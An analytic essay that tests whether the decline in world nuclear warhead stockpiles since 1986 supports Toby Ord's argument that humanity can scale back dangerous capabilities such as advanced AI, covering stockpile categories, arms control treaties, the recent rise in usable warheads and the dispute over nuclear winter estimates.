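# The fall in nuclear stockpiles as evidence that dangerous capabilities can be reduced

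## The warhead count and the argument drawn from it

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. At the start of 2026 they had about 12,187 warheads in total, down from about 70,300 worldwide in 1986. Both figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington. The count rose for four decades after the first bombs of 1945, peaked in the mid-1980s, fell steeply through the 1990s and has declined more slowly since.

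In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that people can pull back from dangers they have created, and he includes the warhead graph. The fall of more than four-fifths seems to demonstrate his point. People built the means of wrecking civilisation and then dismantled most of it, so perhaps they can also scale back other dangerous capabilities, such as those of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A capability here means what an actor can do with what it holds and what it could soon make. How strongly the graph supports this argument depends first on what it counts.

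### What the figures count

A warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, and the missile or bomber that carries it is the delivery vehicle. One missile can carry several warheads, so the number of missiles is a poor guide to the number of warheads. Analysts sort warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases. The military stockpile consists of all warheads the armed forces could use, whether deployed or in storage. Retired warheads are those the armed forces have withdrawn from service but not yet dismantled. The total inventory is the military stockpile plus the retired warheads.

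The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed, 5,733 were in reserve and 2,442 were retired, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026). The organisation is a humanitarian group that supports a ban on nuclear weapons, and its numbers come from the FAS researchers.

The categories also reflect physical differences. Under the definitions in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), an active warhead has a bottle of tritium installed. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays over some years, so crews have to replace it. An inactive warhead is kept at a depot with the bottle removed, but still counts as part of the stockpile, as an active one does. A retired warhead is off its delivery vehicle and does not work, and a dismantled one has been separated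 into parts. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled American warheads are in storage at the Pantex Plant in Texas.

Under these definitions, a government that retires a warhead reduces its military stockpile by one but not its total inventory. The total falls only when technicians dismantle the warhead, perhaps many years later, which leaves the stockpile unchanged. A newly built warhead raises both numbers.

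### The rise and the fall

The figures for the American stockpile are largely official. *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now* (Vaynman and Williams, 2005) puts it at about 200 weapons in 1949. The Department of Energy's declassified series lists 25,540 in 1962 and a maximum of 31,255 in 1967. (Vaynman and Williams, writing before the series was released, put the peak at 31,700 in 1966.) The stockpile then shrank unevenly to about 24,000 in 1980 and stayed near 23,000 for most of the following decade. In 1986, when the world total peaked, the American stockpile was already a quarter below its 1967 maximum.

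The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached more than 40,700 warheads, according to Vaynman and Williams. That figure is an outside estimate, since Moscow has released very little about the size of its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris, 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*).

The two national peaks were nineteen years apart, so their sum of about 72,000 is close to the world total only by coincidence. In 1986 the two stockpiles came to about 64,000 warheads, of which 23,317 were American. The smaller nuclear states account for part of the remaining 6,000 or so in the world total. Retired warheads account for another part, because the global total includes them but the national figures do not, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026). Some of the gap may also come from a mismatch between estimates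 made at different times.

The global stockpile fell from 70,300 warheads to 12,187, a drop of 83 per cent. The American stockpile fell by 88 per cent between 1967 and 2023, to 3,748 warheads.

These are net figures, and the gross ones are much larger. Kristensen and Norris calculate that states built more than 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013, about 97 per cent of them American, Soviet or Russian. By 2013 the United States had dismantled almost 59,000 of its own, around 46,000 during the Cold War and only some 13,000 after 1990. Yet its stockpile never dropped below 20,000 from 1962 until the end of the Cold War, because it was replacing old models with new ones. A large number of dismantled warheads is therefore not a sign of disarmament by itself. After 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, stopped replacing most of the warheads they dismantled.

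Kristensen and colleagues place the great majority of the reduction in the 1990s. The American stockpile fell from 19,008 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1991 to 13,708 a year later, the largest one-year drop on record. It then declined slowly for a decade, from about 11,500 in 1993 to 10,000 in 2003, before falling to 5,709 in 2007. Between 2017 and 2023 it fell by only 74 warheads.

### Why the two counts now move in opposite directions

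The total inventory of nuclear warheads is still falling, but the military stockpile, meaning the warheads available for use, is growing. In the series that Norwegian People's Aid publishes with the FAS researchers, the stockpile reached a low of 9,272 in 2017. In 2025 it rose for the ninth year in a row, and by early 2026 it was 473 warheads, or about 5 per cent, above the low.

The figures for a single year show how both statements can be true. In the table, the 2025 numbers of usable and retired warheads are calculated by subtraction, using the totals and changes that Norwegian People's Aid reports.

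| | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 9,604 | 9,745 | +141 |
| Retired warheads | 2,727 | 2,442 | −285 |
| Total inventory | 12,331 | 12,187 | −144 |

The armed forces gained 141 usable warheads on paper. Over the same twelve months, the number of retired warheads awaiting dismantlement fell by 285, because Russia and the United States were still taking apart weapons they had withdrawn long before. The total therefore fell, and anyone who follows only that figure would mistake the clearing of this backlog for a continuing reduction in usable warheads.

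*World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a slightly different figure for the rise in usable warheads during 2025, roughly 130. It also gives a total of 9,745 for January 2026, so the disagreement is about the size of the stockpile a year earlier and matters little.

Several countries contribute to the growth. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025. Kristensen and Norris put it at roughly 250 in 2013. Norwegian People's Aid also lists India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as having expanded their arsenals in 2025. France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads for the first time in decades. Britain raised its warhead ceiling in 2021, though there is no public evidence that its stockpile has begun to grow.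 The American stockpile has stayed about level, at an estimated 3,700 warheads.

The estimated one-year rise is very uncertain, mainly because Russia's stockpile is hard to estimate. Kristensen and Korda think Russia's military stockpile is probably closer to 4,400 warheads, while the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that it was approximately 4,600. That gap of 200 is larger than the estimated worldwide increase for the year. Part of the recorded Russian increase also came from the two researchers revising their estimate in light of new information, rather than from new warheads. The size of the American backlog of warheads awaiting dismantlement is uncertain too. The Department of Energy put it at approximately 2,000 in September 2023, and the FAS researchers put it at 1,342 in early 2026. A drop that large would require a much faster pace than the 69 warheads the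 United States dismantled in fiscal year 2023.

Official data are also getting scarcer. Britain and France have stopped disclosing details of their arsenals, and the latest published US stockpile figure is for September 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, ending another source of declarations. The case for a real upturn therefore rests on the nine-year run and the number of states involved. Norwegian People's Aid itself advises reading the estimates over several years at a time, and on that basis the upturn looks real but small.

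Norwegian People's Aid expects that the total number of warheads could soon rise for the first time since 1986, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes a reversal as likely in the coming years. Hans Kristensen, who leads the FAS estimates, told reporters in Geneva that "the era of nuclear reduction is over" (Euronews, 2026). US dismantlement has slowed from 1,393 warheads in fiscal year 1995 to 648 in 2008 and 69 in 2023, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year. If governments dismantled every retired warhead and neither retired nor built any more, the total would stop falling at 9,745.

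The increase of 473 usable warheads is tiny compared with the fall of 58,000 in the total, and it is not a return to the 1980s. SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has in its stockpile now. Almost all of the reduction has lasted so far. But the number of usable warheads is now rising, so anyone who argues from falling stockpiles has to specify whether they mean total warheads or usable ones.

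### What Ord says about nuclear weapons and human choice

Ord's *The Precipice* is about existential risks, meaning risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest case. A worldwide collapse from which civilisation could never recover would also qualify, and so would humanity becoming permanently locked into a terrible form of society. A new dark age that people eventually recovered from would not qualify, however dreadful.

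In the book, Ord dates the present period of danger from the first atomic bomb. He argues that since then humanity has had the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to be trusted with it. He is still hopeful, because the fact that the greatest risks come from human action "shows us that human action can address them". Defeatism, he adds, would be unwarranted and would help bring about the outcome that defeatists expect.

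This argument does not depend on warhead data, and it is weaker than it may sound. People who together produce a danger may not be able to stop producing it when each has their own reasons to carry on, just as drivers cause traffic jams that no single driver can end. A historical case in which rivals did stop would greatly strengthen the argument, and the nuclear record is the obvious candidate.

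Ord draws a narrower lesson from nuclear history. He concludes from decades of protest and argument about nuclear war that a threat to humanity's whole future can cause serious worry around the world, among both leaders and ordinary people. This leaves open whether the worry achieved anything. In the same passage, he writes that the risk diminished with the end of the Cold War. He credits a political change there and does not mention smaller arsenals.

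Ord does not treat the matter as closed either. He thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons probably still comes from the enormous American and Russian arsenals. By contrast, he argues, North Korea's arsenal had less than 1 per cent as many warheads as either and posed little threat to humanity's long-term potential, though its use would be horrific. The more distant dangers he lists include other nations building huge stockpiles of their own and shifts in world politics "igniting another arms race between great powers".

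He also expects engineered pathogens and advanced AI to be more like nuclear weapons than like climate change, in that the danger will come from sudden breakthroughs and the actions of a few. He is comparing how these threats arise, which is a separate matter from whether people could dismantle them afterwards.

Four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed its assessments in a lecture at an effective altruism conference. In the published text, *The Precipice Revisited*, dated 4 February 2024, he recalls the graph of stockpiles falling since 1986. He says people had got used to that decline and thought the challenge was to speed it up, but he now considers an increase in stockpiles "the most likely possibility". He concludes that "nuclear risk is up", and points to the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction after a foundation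 that had supplied about 45 per cent of the money withdrew.

Current estimates put the military stockpile's low point in 2017, three years before the book and nearly seven before the lecture. The stockpile then began to rise, while the total inventory has kept falling.

In the lecture, Ord ties the number of warheads to the size of the stakes. He explains that one reason he had not rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher was that no known scientific pathway led from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and he worries that this may no longer hold if arsenals grow much larger. He also says that what the nuclear risk community does may make the difference between a dramatic rise in warheads and a mild one, or between a mild rise and stability.

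### The argument in four premises

None of these passages moves from the falling curve to a general claim that humanity can take back a dangerous capability once it has one. That stronger argument is a reconstruction. It joins Ord's claim about human action to his graph and lets the graph serve as the proof. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by more than four-fifths.
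2. People brought that fall about.
3. The fall made the world less dangerous.
4. People can do the same with other dangerous technologies, including AI.

If all four hold, humanity can reduce a dangerous capability that it has created, and has good reason to try.

The argument is attractive because one real case is enough to show that something is possible, even if reductions are rare or difficult. But it has to be the right kind of case, and the warhead count alone cannot establish that. If warheads disappeared because a state went bankrupt or because old designs had lost their purpose, the fall would be much weaker evidence for deliberate restraint. Even after a large reduction, the remaining warheads might be able to do nearly as much harm. And a method that works on metal objects in guarded bunkers may have no counterpart for other technologies.

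When discussing climate change in his lecture, Ord distinguishes between lowering a risk, as when people cut emissions, and discovering that it was lower all along, as when scientists narrow their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The same distinction helps explain changes in the warhead count. Nearly all of the fall since 1986 happened because tens of thousands of weapons were dismantled. The small recent rise comes partly from new Chinese and Indian warheads, but part of the Russian increase reflects a change in analysts' estimates.

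The first premise is the most secure of the four, as long as it states the period it covers. The total inventory has fallen by 83 per cent since 1986 and is still falling slowly. But the number of warheads that armed forces could use fell only until 2017 and has risen every year since.

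## Why the number fell: treaties, unilateral cuts and the end of the Cold War

The second premise is that people brought the fall about. They did in the sense that governments ordered the reductions and technicians took the warheads apart. But the argument depends on whether rivals bargained away weapons they would rather have kept, or only cleared out weapons they no longer wanted.

Between 1987 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed four treaties that required cuts and took effect. In the autumn of 1991, each also began withdrawing thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

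### What each agreement covered

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years to destroy them and their launchers. They eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The inspections were the most thorough the two countries had ever accepted. They covered 130 Soviet and 31 American sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* sets out the rules, which let inspectors arrive on as little as 16 hours' notice and let each side watch the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

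The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, covered strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that each country could use to strike the other's homeland. It allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles carrying 6,000 warheads, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The 6,000 was an accounting figure because, as Collina explains, the two sides assigned a certain number of warheads to each delivery system and did not count the warheads themselves. They had to destroy surplus delivery vehicles under inspection, and they exchanged data on their forces, including the signals that missiles transmit during test flights.

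Two months after signing START I, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its land-based and sea-based short-range nuclear weapons, more than 2,000 in all. These weapons, also called tactical or non-strategic, include artillery shells, depth charges and warheads for battlefield missiles. No treaty had limited them. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 study *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia*, Bush did not consult Congress and said he would go ahead whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and short-range missile warheads, and to take short-range weapons off ships. Neither leader asked for inspections, so there are still only estimates of the size of the Soviet withdrawal.

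The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It contained no detailed definitions and no way for either side to verify that the other was complying. George W. Bush had announced the American cuts in November 2001 and had planned to make them without a treaty. But Vladimir Putin wanted a formal agreement, and senators insisted that any binding document come to them for approval.

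New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, brought inspections back and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. The parties now counted the warheads actually on each missile. A bomber still counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

### Inspectors never watched a warhead being destroyed

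None of the four treaties required either side to destroy any warheads. The INF Treaty allowed each side to remove a missile's warhead and guidance system before the missile reached the destruction site. Inspectors then watched crews burn or blow up the rocket stages and crush the empty nose section. Kristensen and Norris found that arms control agreements generally did not require countries to destroy warheads, and also did not cover stored or short-range warheads.

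This is partly because satellites can see a missile silo or a submarine in port, but a warhead can be hidden in any guarded bunker, and an inspector who examines one closely may learn how it works. The two governments did plan to go further. Their plans for a START III treaty, quoted by the Arms Control Association, included "the destruction of strategic nuclear warheads", but they never concluded the treaty.

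The Congressional Research Service describes every reduction in the American stockpile as unilateral because the treaties did not cover warheads in storage. That is legally correct, but the treaties may still have contributed to the reductions, since a government that has promised to scrap a missile has less use for the missile's warheads and may well retire them. The timing of the reductions is better evidence of their cause than their legal status is.

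### Setting the treaties against the yearly counts

The U.S. Department of Energy reports the size of the American stockpile at the end of each fiscal year. The table divides the fall of 27,507 warheads between 1967 and 2023 into periods that match the agreements, with changes and percentages calculated from the department's figures.

| Period | Stockpile at start and end | Fall | Share of total fall | Agreements and decisions |
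|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1987 | 31,255 to 23,575 | 7,680 | 28% | No treaty requiring reductions |
| 1987–1991 | 23,575 to 19,008 | 4,567 | 17% | INF Treaty carried out |
| 1991–1994 | 19,008 to 10,979 | 8,029 | 29% | Unilateral withdrawals; START I signed but not yet in force |
| 1994–2003 | 10,979 to 10,027 | 952 | 3% | START I carried out |
| 2003–2010 | 10,027 to 5,066 | 4,961 | 18% | Moscow Treaty; George W. Bush's stockpile cuts |
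| 2010–2023 | 5,066 to 3,748 | 1,318 | 5% | New START |

More than a quarter of the American decline came before the first reduction treaty. An earlier agreement, SALT I of 1972, capped the number of missiles but not warheads, and the stockpile grew by about 2,000 over the next two years. The early reductions came mainly from ordinary military planning. American and NATO officials thought fewer, more modern weapons would deter the Soviet Union just as well. When NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe, it also decided to remove 1,000 older nuclear weapons, and in 1983 its defence ministers agreed to remove another 1,400.

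The INF Treaty can explain only a little of the fall that followed. The American missiles it covered had one warhead each, so they accounted for at most 846 of the 4,567 warheads that left the American stockpile between 1987 and 1991. The treaty could have had a larger effect on the world total, because the Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads. Even if every Soviet missile it covered had carried three, which the older ones did not, the treaty would account for about 6,400 warheads, or 11 per cent of the worldwide fall since 1986.

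The effect of START I is harder to judge. Most of the American decline was over before the treaty entered into force in December 1994, and the stockpile hardly changed in the nine years after that. But both governments had known the limits since July 1991 and began cutting before the treaty took effect. By 1996, five years ahead of the deadline, the United States had made 99 per cent of the required cuts in delivery vehicles and the former Soviet states 82 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. START I therefore probably caused some of the drop between 1991 and 1994. Some of its effect would also not appear in the stockpile figures, because a warhead moved from a missile to a reserve depot is still counted.

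The next big drop coincides with the Moscow Treaty, but the treaty covered only deployed strategic warheads. The Congressional Research Service attributes the reduction in the wider stockpile to a new assessment of military needs after 2001, which the Bush administration acted on without expecting Russia to do the same. New START coincides with the last 5 per cent, and part of that probably came from retiring a sea-launched cruise missile the treaty did not cover.

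On a generous count, the treaties account for 8,077 warheads, or 29 per cent of the American fall. This count includes the 846 INF warheads and every reduction after 1994. Adding the whole of the 1991–94 drop, on the assumption that START I caused it, would raise the share to 59 per cent. That is certainly too high, because the unilateral withdrawals happened in those same years.

No comparable official series exists for the Soviet Union and Russia. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* estimates that the Soviet arsenal held 38,582 warheads in 1985 and that the Russian arsenal held 18,179 in 1995 and 7,000 in 2005. Figures ten years apart cannot separate the effect of a treaty signed in 1991 from that of the Soviet Union's collapse the same year.

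### Competing explanations

Public protest had no visible effect on the number of American warheads while the protests were at their height. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and huge crowds marched in Western Europe against the new NATO missiles. The American stockpile was about 23,200 warheads in 1981 and about 23,600 in 1987, and NATO deployed the missiles in West Germany, Italy and Britain on schedule. If the movement mattered, it was by making leaders more willing to negotiate, but it is not possible to tell from the warhead counts whether it did.

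The case for diplomacy is better. The Soviet arsenal peaked in 1986, a year after Gorbachev came to power, when few people expected the Soviet Union to break up. In January of that year he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the 1987 INF Treaty he accepted on-site inspections and gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did, including SS-20s, accurate mobile missiles that had worried NATO for a decade. The United States gave up missiles it had begun deploying in Europe only in 1983. Both sides therefore gave up modern weapons, and they agreed to do so four years before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse cannot explain the treaty.

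The INF Treaty originated partly in domestic politics. *No Losers*, Perkovich's paper on arms control for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating intermediate-range missiles. One motive was that a hawkish administration had to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to pay for new weapons. To general surprise, the Soviet government accepted six years later.

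The end of the Cold War best explains the steepest part of the fall. Short-range weapons in Europe were there to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and they lost most of their purpose when it dissolved in July 1991. In August a failed coup against Gorbachev raised doubts about who would control Soviet warheads, which made the weapons themselves a danger. Bush announced his withdrawals the following month, and the Pentagon called them "sound military policy" regardless of how the Soviets responded.

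Yet the end of the Cold War did not automatically shrink the American arsenal. The stockpile stayed above 10,000 warheads from 1994 to 2003, when Russia was weak and relations were fairly good, because the Clinton administration authorised no further large cuts. It then fell by nearly half under George W. Bush. Both administrations had far more warheads than they needed, but only Bush's chose to make further large cuts.

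Cost mattered most in Moscow. Many American analysts in the 1990s expected economic pressure to shrink Russia's forces with or without a treaty, as old weapons wore out faster than factories replaced them. Kristensen later forecast that Russia would soon have fewer than 500 strategic delivery vehicles, less than a third of what START I permitted. A limit that high was hardly forcing Russia to make cuts. American leaders also worried about the expense, though they seldom acted on it. In 1967, the year the American stockpile peaked, President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier in a secret letter that a further build-up would mean "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

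This record supports the view that treaties mostly formalized cuts that governments already wanted. The Moscow Treaty did so almost openly. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) reports that critics of New START made a similar point, arguing that Russia was likely to reduce its forces anyway. Treaties could even add to arsenals. Perkovich notes that American presidents usually had to win over military leaders and senators by funding weapons that the agreement did not cover, and concludes that "actual nuclear disarmament is rarely negotiated".

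Defenders of treaties reply that governments were willing to have fewer weapons only because they knew what the other side had. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) says that treaties "allowed" the two countries to make enormous reductions, a more careful claim than saying treaties forced them. Inspections and data exchanges gave each side less reason to assume the worst. There is also direct evidence that a limit could restrict deployment. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads, one below the New START ceiling. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that, to comply, Russia is thought to have put fewer warheads on several types of missile than they can carry. The ceiling evidently held down the number of warheads on missiles, though the rest could go into storage.

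So the second premise is true, but in a weaker form than the argument needs. Political leaders made the decisions, and different leaders might have kept far more weapons. But they mostly gave up weapons they no longer needed against a rival they feared less. The INF Treaty is the best example of the harder kind of restraint, and it accounts for at most about a tenth of the fall.

### Whether the restraint lasted

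The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. It had accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a ground-launched missile of prohibited range. Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated, and thinks Moscow tends to violate agreements while Washington tends to leave them. He suggests that a state may cheat because the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, in which case an agreement needs occasional adjustment to survive.

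New START broke down more slowly. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russian participation and ended inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sharing data as well. The State Department judged that Russia probably exceeded the warhead limit towards the end of 2025, though not on a large scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

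The treaty could not legally be extended again. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits, without verification, for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty ended, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that limits from 2010 were "no longer relevant" while another power was expanding its arsenal so quickly, in remarks quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026).

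Six days later Russian officials said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Reports also described an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in their arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* that without inspections or agreed definitions, either side could do more or less what it liked.

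The two countries could undo some reductions much faster than others. Rebuilding the tens of thousands of dismantled warheads would take a huge industrial effort, but they could put stored warheads back on missiles and bombers without one. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that American crews could load bombers within days or weeks and add warheads to submarines over many months. If both countries filled every available place on their missiles and bombers, which the organisation considers highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

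Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration included no cuts and no plan to negotiate any. China has consistently refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. At a news conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said it would not force anyone to comply.

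## Whether fewer warheads meant less danger

The third premise is that the fall in warheads made the world less dangerous. That depends on the total explosive power of the arsenals, the harm a war would do, the chance of a war, and the ability to rebuild, which don't have to fall when the number of warheads does. A country can dismantle thousands of old bombs and still be able to destroy its rivals, be just as likely to get into a war by accident, and know how to build the bombs again.

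### Explosive power fell before the count did

A weapon's yield, or explosive power, is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tonnes. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,500 megatons (millions of tonnes), according to figures the Department of Energy declassified in the 1990s. By 1985, before the world's warhead count peaked, it had fallen by three-quarters to around 5,200 megatons. Between 1960 and 1967 the number of American warheads grew by about two-thirds while their combined yield shrank.

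Warheads became less powerful because they became more accurate. Early bombers carried weapons of ten megatons or more partly because they might miss by a long way. Against a buried target such as a missile silo, halving the typical miss distance helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight. Smaller warheads also waste less energy. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield raised to the power of two-thirds, so ten 100-kiloton warheads devastate about twice as much ground as a single one-megaton bomb. Much of the enormous fall in total yield reflects better engineering and did little to reduce the armed forces' ability to destroy things.

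### The harm a war would do

Nuclear explosions kill directly through blast, heat and radiation, but the highest death estimates are for famine. Bombs dropped on cities would start enormous fires. If the soot rose into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, rain could not wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. Crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

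Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* cites their main results as over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. The first five rows of the table are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war involving the United States, its allies and Russia.

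| Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

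The famine figures depend on pessimistic assumptions about how people would respond, namely that countries stop trading food, stored food runs out in the first year, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Under the most optimistic assumptions, in which people eat all the crops now fed to animals, waste nothing and share food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone after any of the wars except the largest. In that war, crop production falls by about 90 per cent, and no change in diet or sharing comes close to making up the loss.

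Deaths in the model rise more slowly than the number of weapons. The largest war uses almost nine times as many weapons as the 500-weapon war but leaves only about twice as many people without food. The number of people without food also depends on yield, more than doubling in the 250-weapon wars as the yield rises from 15 to 100 kilotons. Governments would have to eliminate about 95 per cent of today's military stockpile to get down to 500 usable weapons, and on these figures those 500 could still starve 2.5 billion people.

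The scenarios are not forecasts, though, and some are hard to match with real arsenals. SIPRI estimated that India and Pakistan had about 350 warheads between them in early 2025, too few for the 500-weapon war. Most outside analysts also think the typical yields of those warheads are well below 100 kilotons. In the largest scenario, 4,400 weapons hit cities, which is more than the 4,012 warheads deployed worldwide at the start of 2026 but less than half the military stockpile. In a real war, many warheads would also be aimed at silos and bases away from cities.

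The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, proposes a smaller war as a baseline for future research. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee thought a country was more likely to use around half its arsenal than all of it, and criticised older studies for imagining exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, which the world no longer has.

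That criticism is also good evidence for the third premise, because states could have fought such a war in 1986 and no longer can. But the benefit may be smaller than the fall in warhead numbers suggests. The National Academies also note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, after which more burning cities would add little cooling. They would still add direct deaths and radioactive fallout, which the committee did not study.

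Soot could also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations in which 150 million tonnes of soot destroys about 75 per cent of the world's ozone at the worst point. As the smoke cleared, survivors would face much stronger ultraviolet light.

### The dispute over soot

All of this depends on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in earlier studies. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removes it, and none of the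 simulations produced a nuclear winter.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist and one of Xia's co-authors, objected with several colleagues that the simulated city had too little to burn and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume. The Los Alamos team's *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) reports further runs with more fuel and defends the wind speed and the length of the simulation, but accepts that condensation needs more research. The team also agreed that its fire had not become a firestorm, a blaze so intense that it draws in air from all sides, but considered firestorms unlikely in the concrete-built centres of Indian and Pakistani cities.

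Condensation could determine whether a firestorm's plume reaches the stratosphere. In later simulations, plumes rose that high only in moist air.

The amount of fuel matters just as much. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same 100-weapon war with different amounts of burning material. They found no effect on average global climate when each square centimetre of city supplied one gram of fuel. With 16 grams, and fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

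Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that university scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in keeping nuclear strikes credible, have mostly played it down. The pattern is real, but the Livermore result does not fit it neatly, and where a scientist works does not show how much of a city would burn. In the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon, another of Xia's co-authors, notes that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no US federal agency has set up a research programme. A United Nations scientific panel expects to report in 2027.

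The dispute affects the third premise. If the Los Alamos team is right, most deaths would come from the explosions themselves, and those deaths rise more steadily with the number of weapons, so the cuts since 1986 would have greatly reduced the potential harm. If Xia and colleagues are right, the cuts achieved less, because even a small part of the remaining stockpile could cause a worldwide famine. The Los Alamos study also provides little reassurance about a war between the United States and Russia, since it covered only 100 small weapons.

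### The chance of a war

A smaller arsenal can be as easy to launch by mistake as a large one. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Both countries keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, so that a leader can fire them before incoming warheads destroy them. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads were on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. A president who received a warning might have less than ten minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

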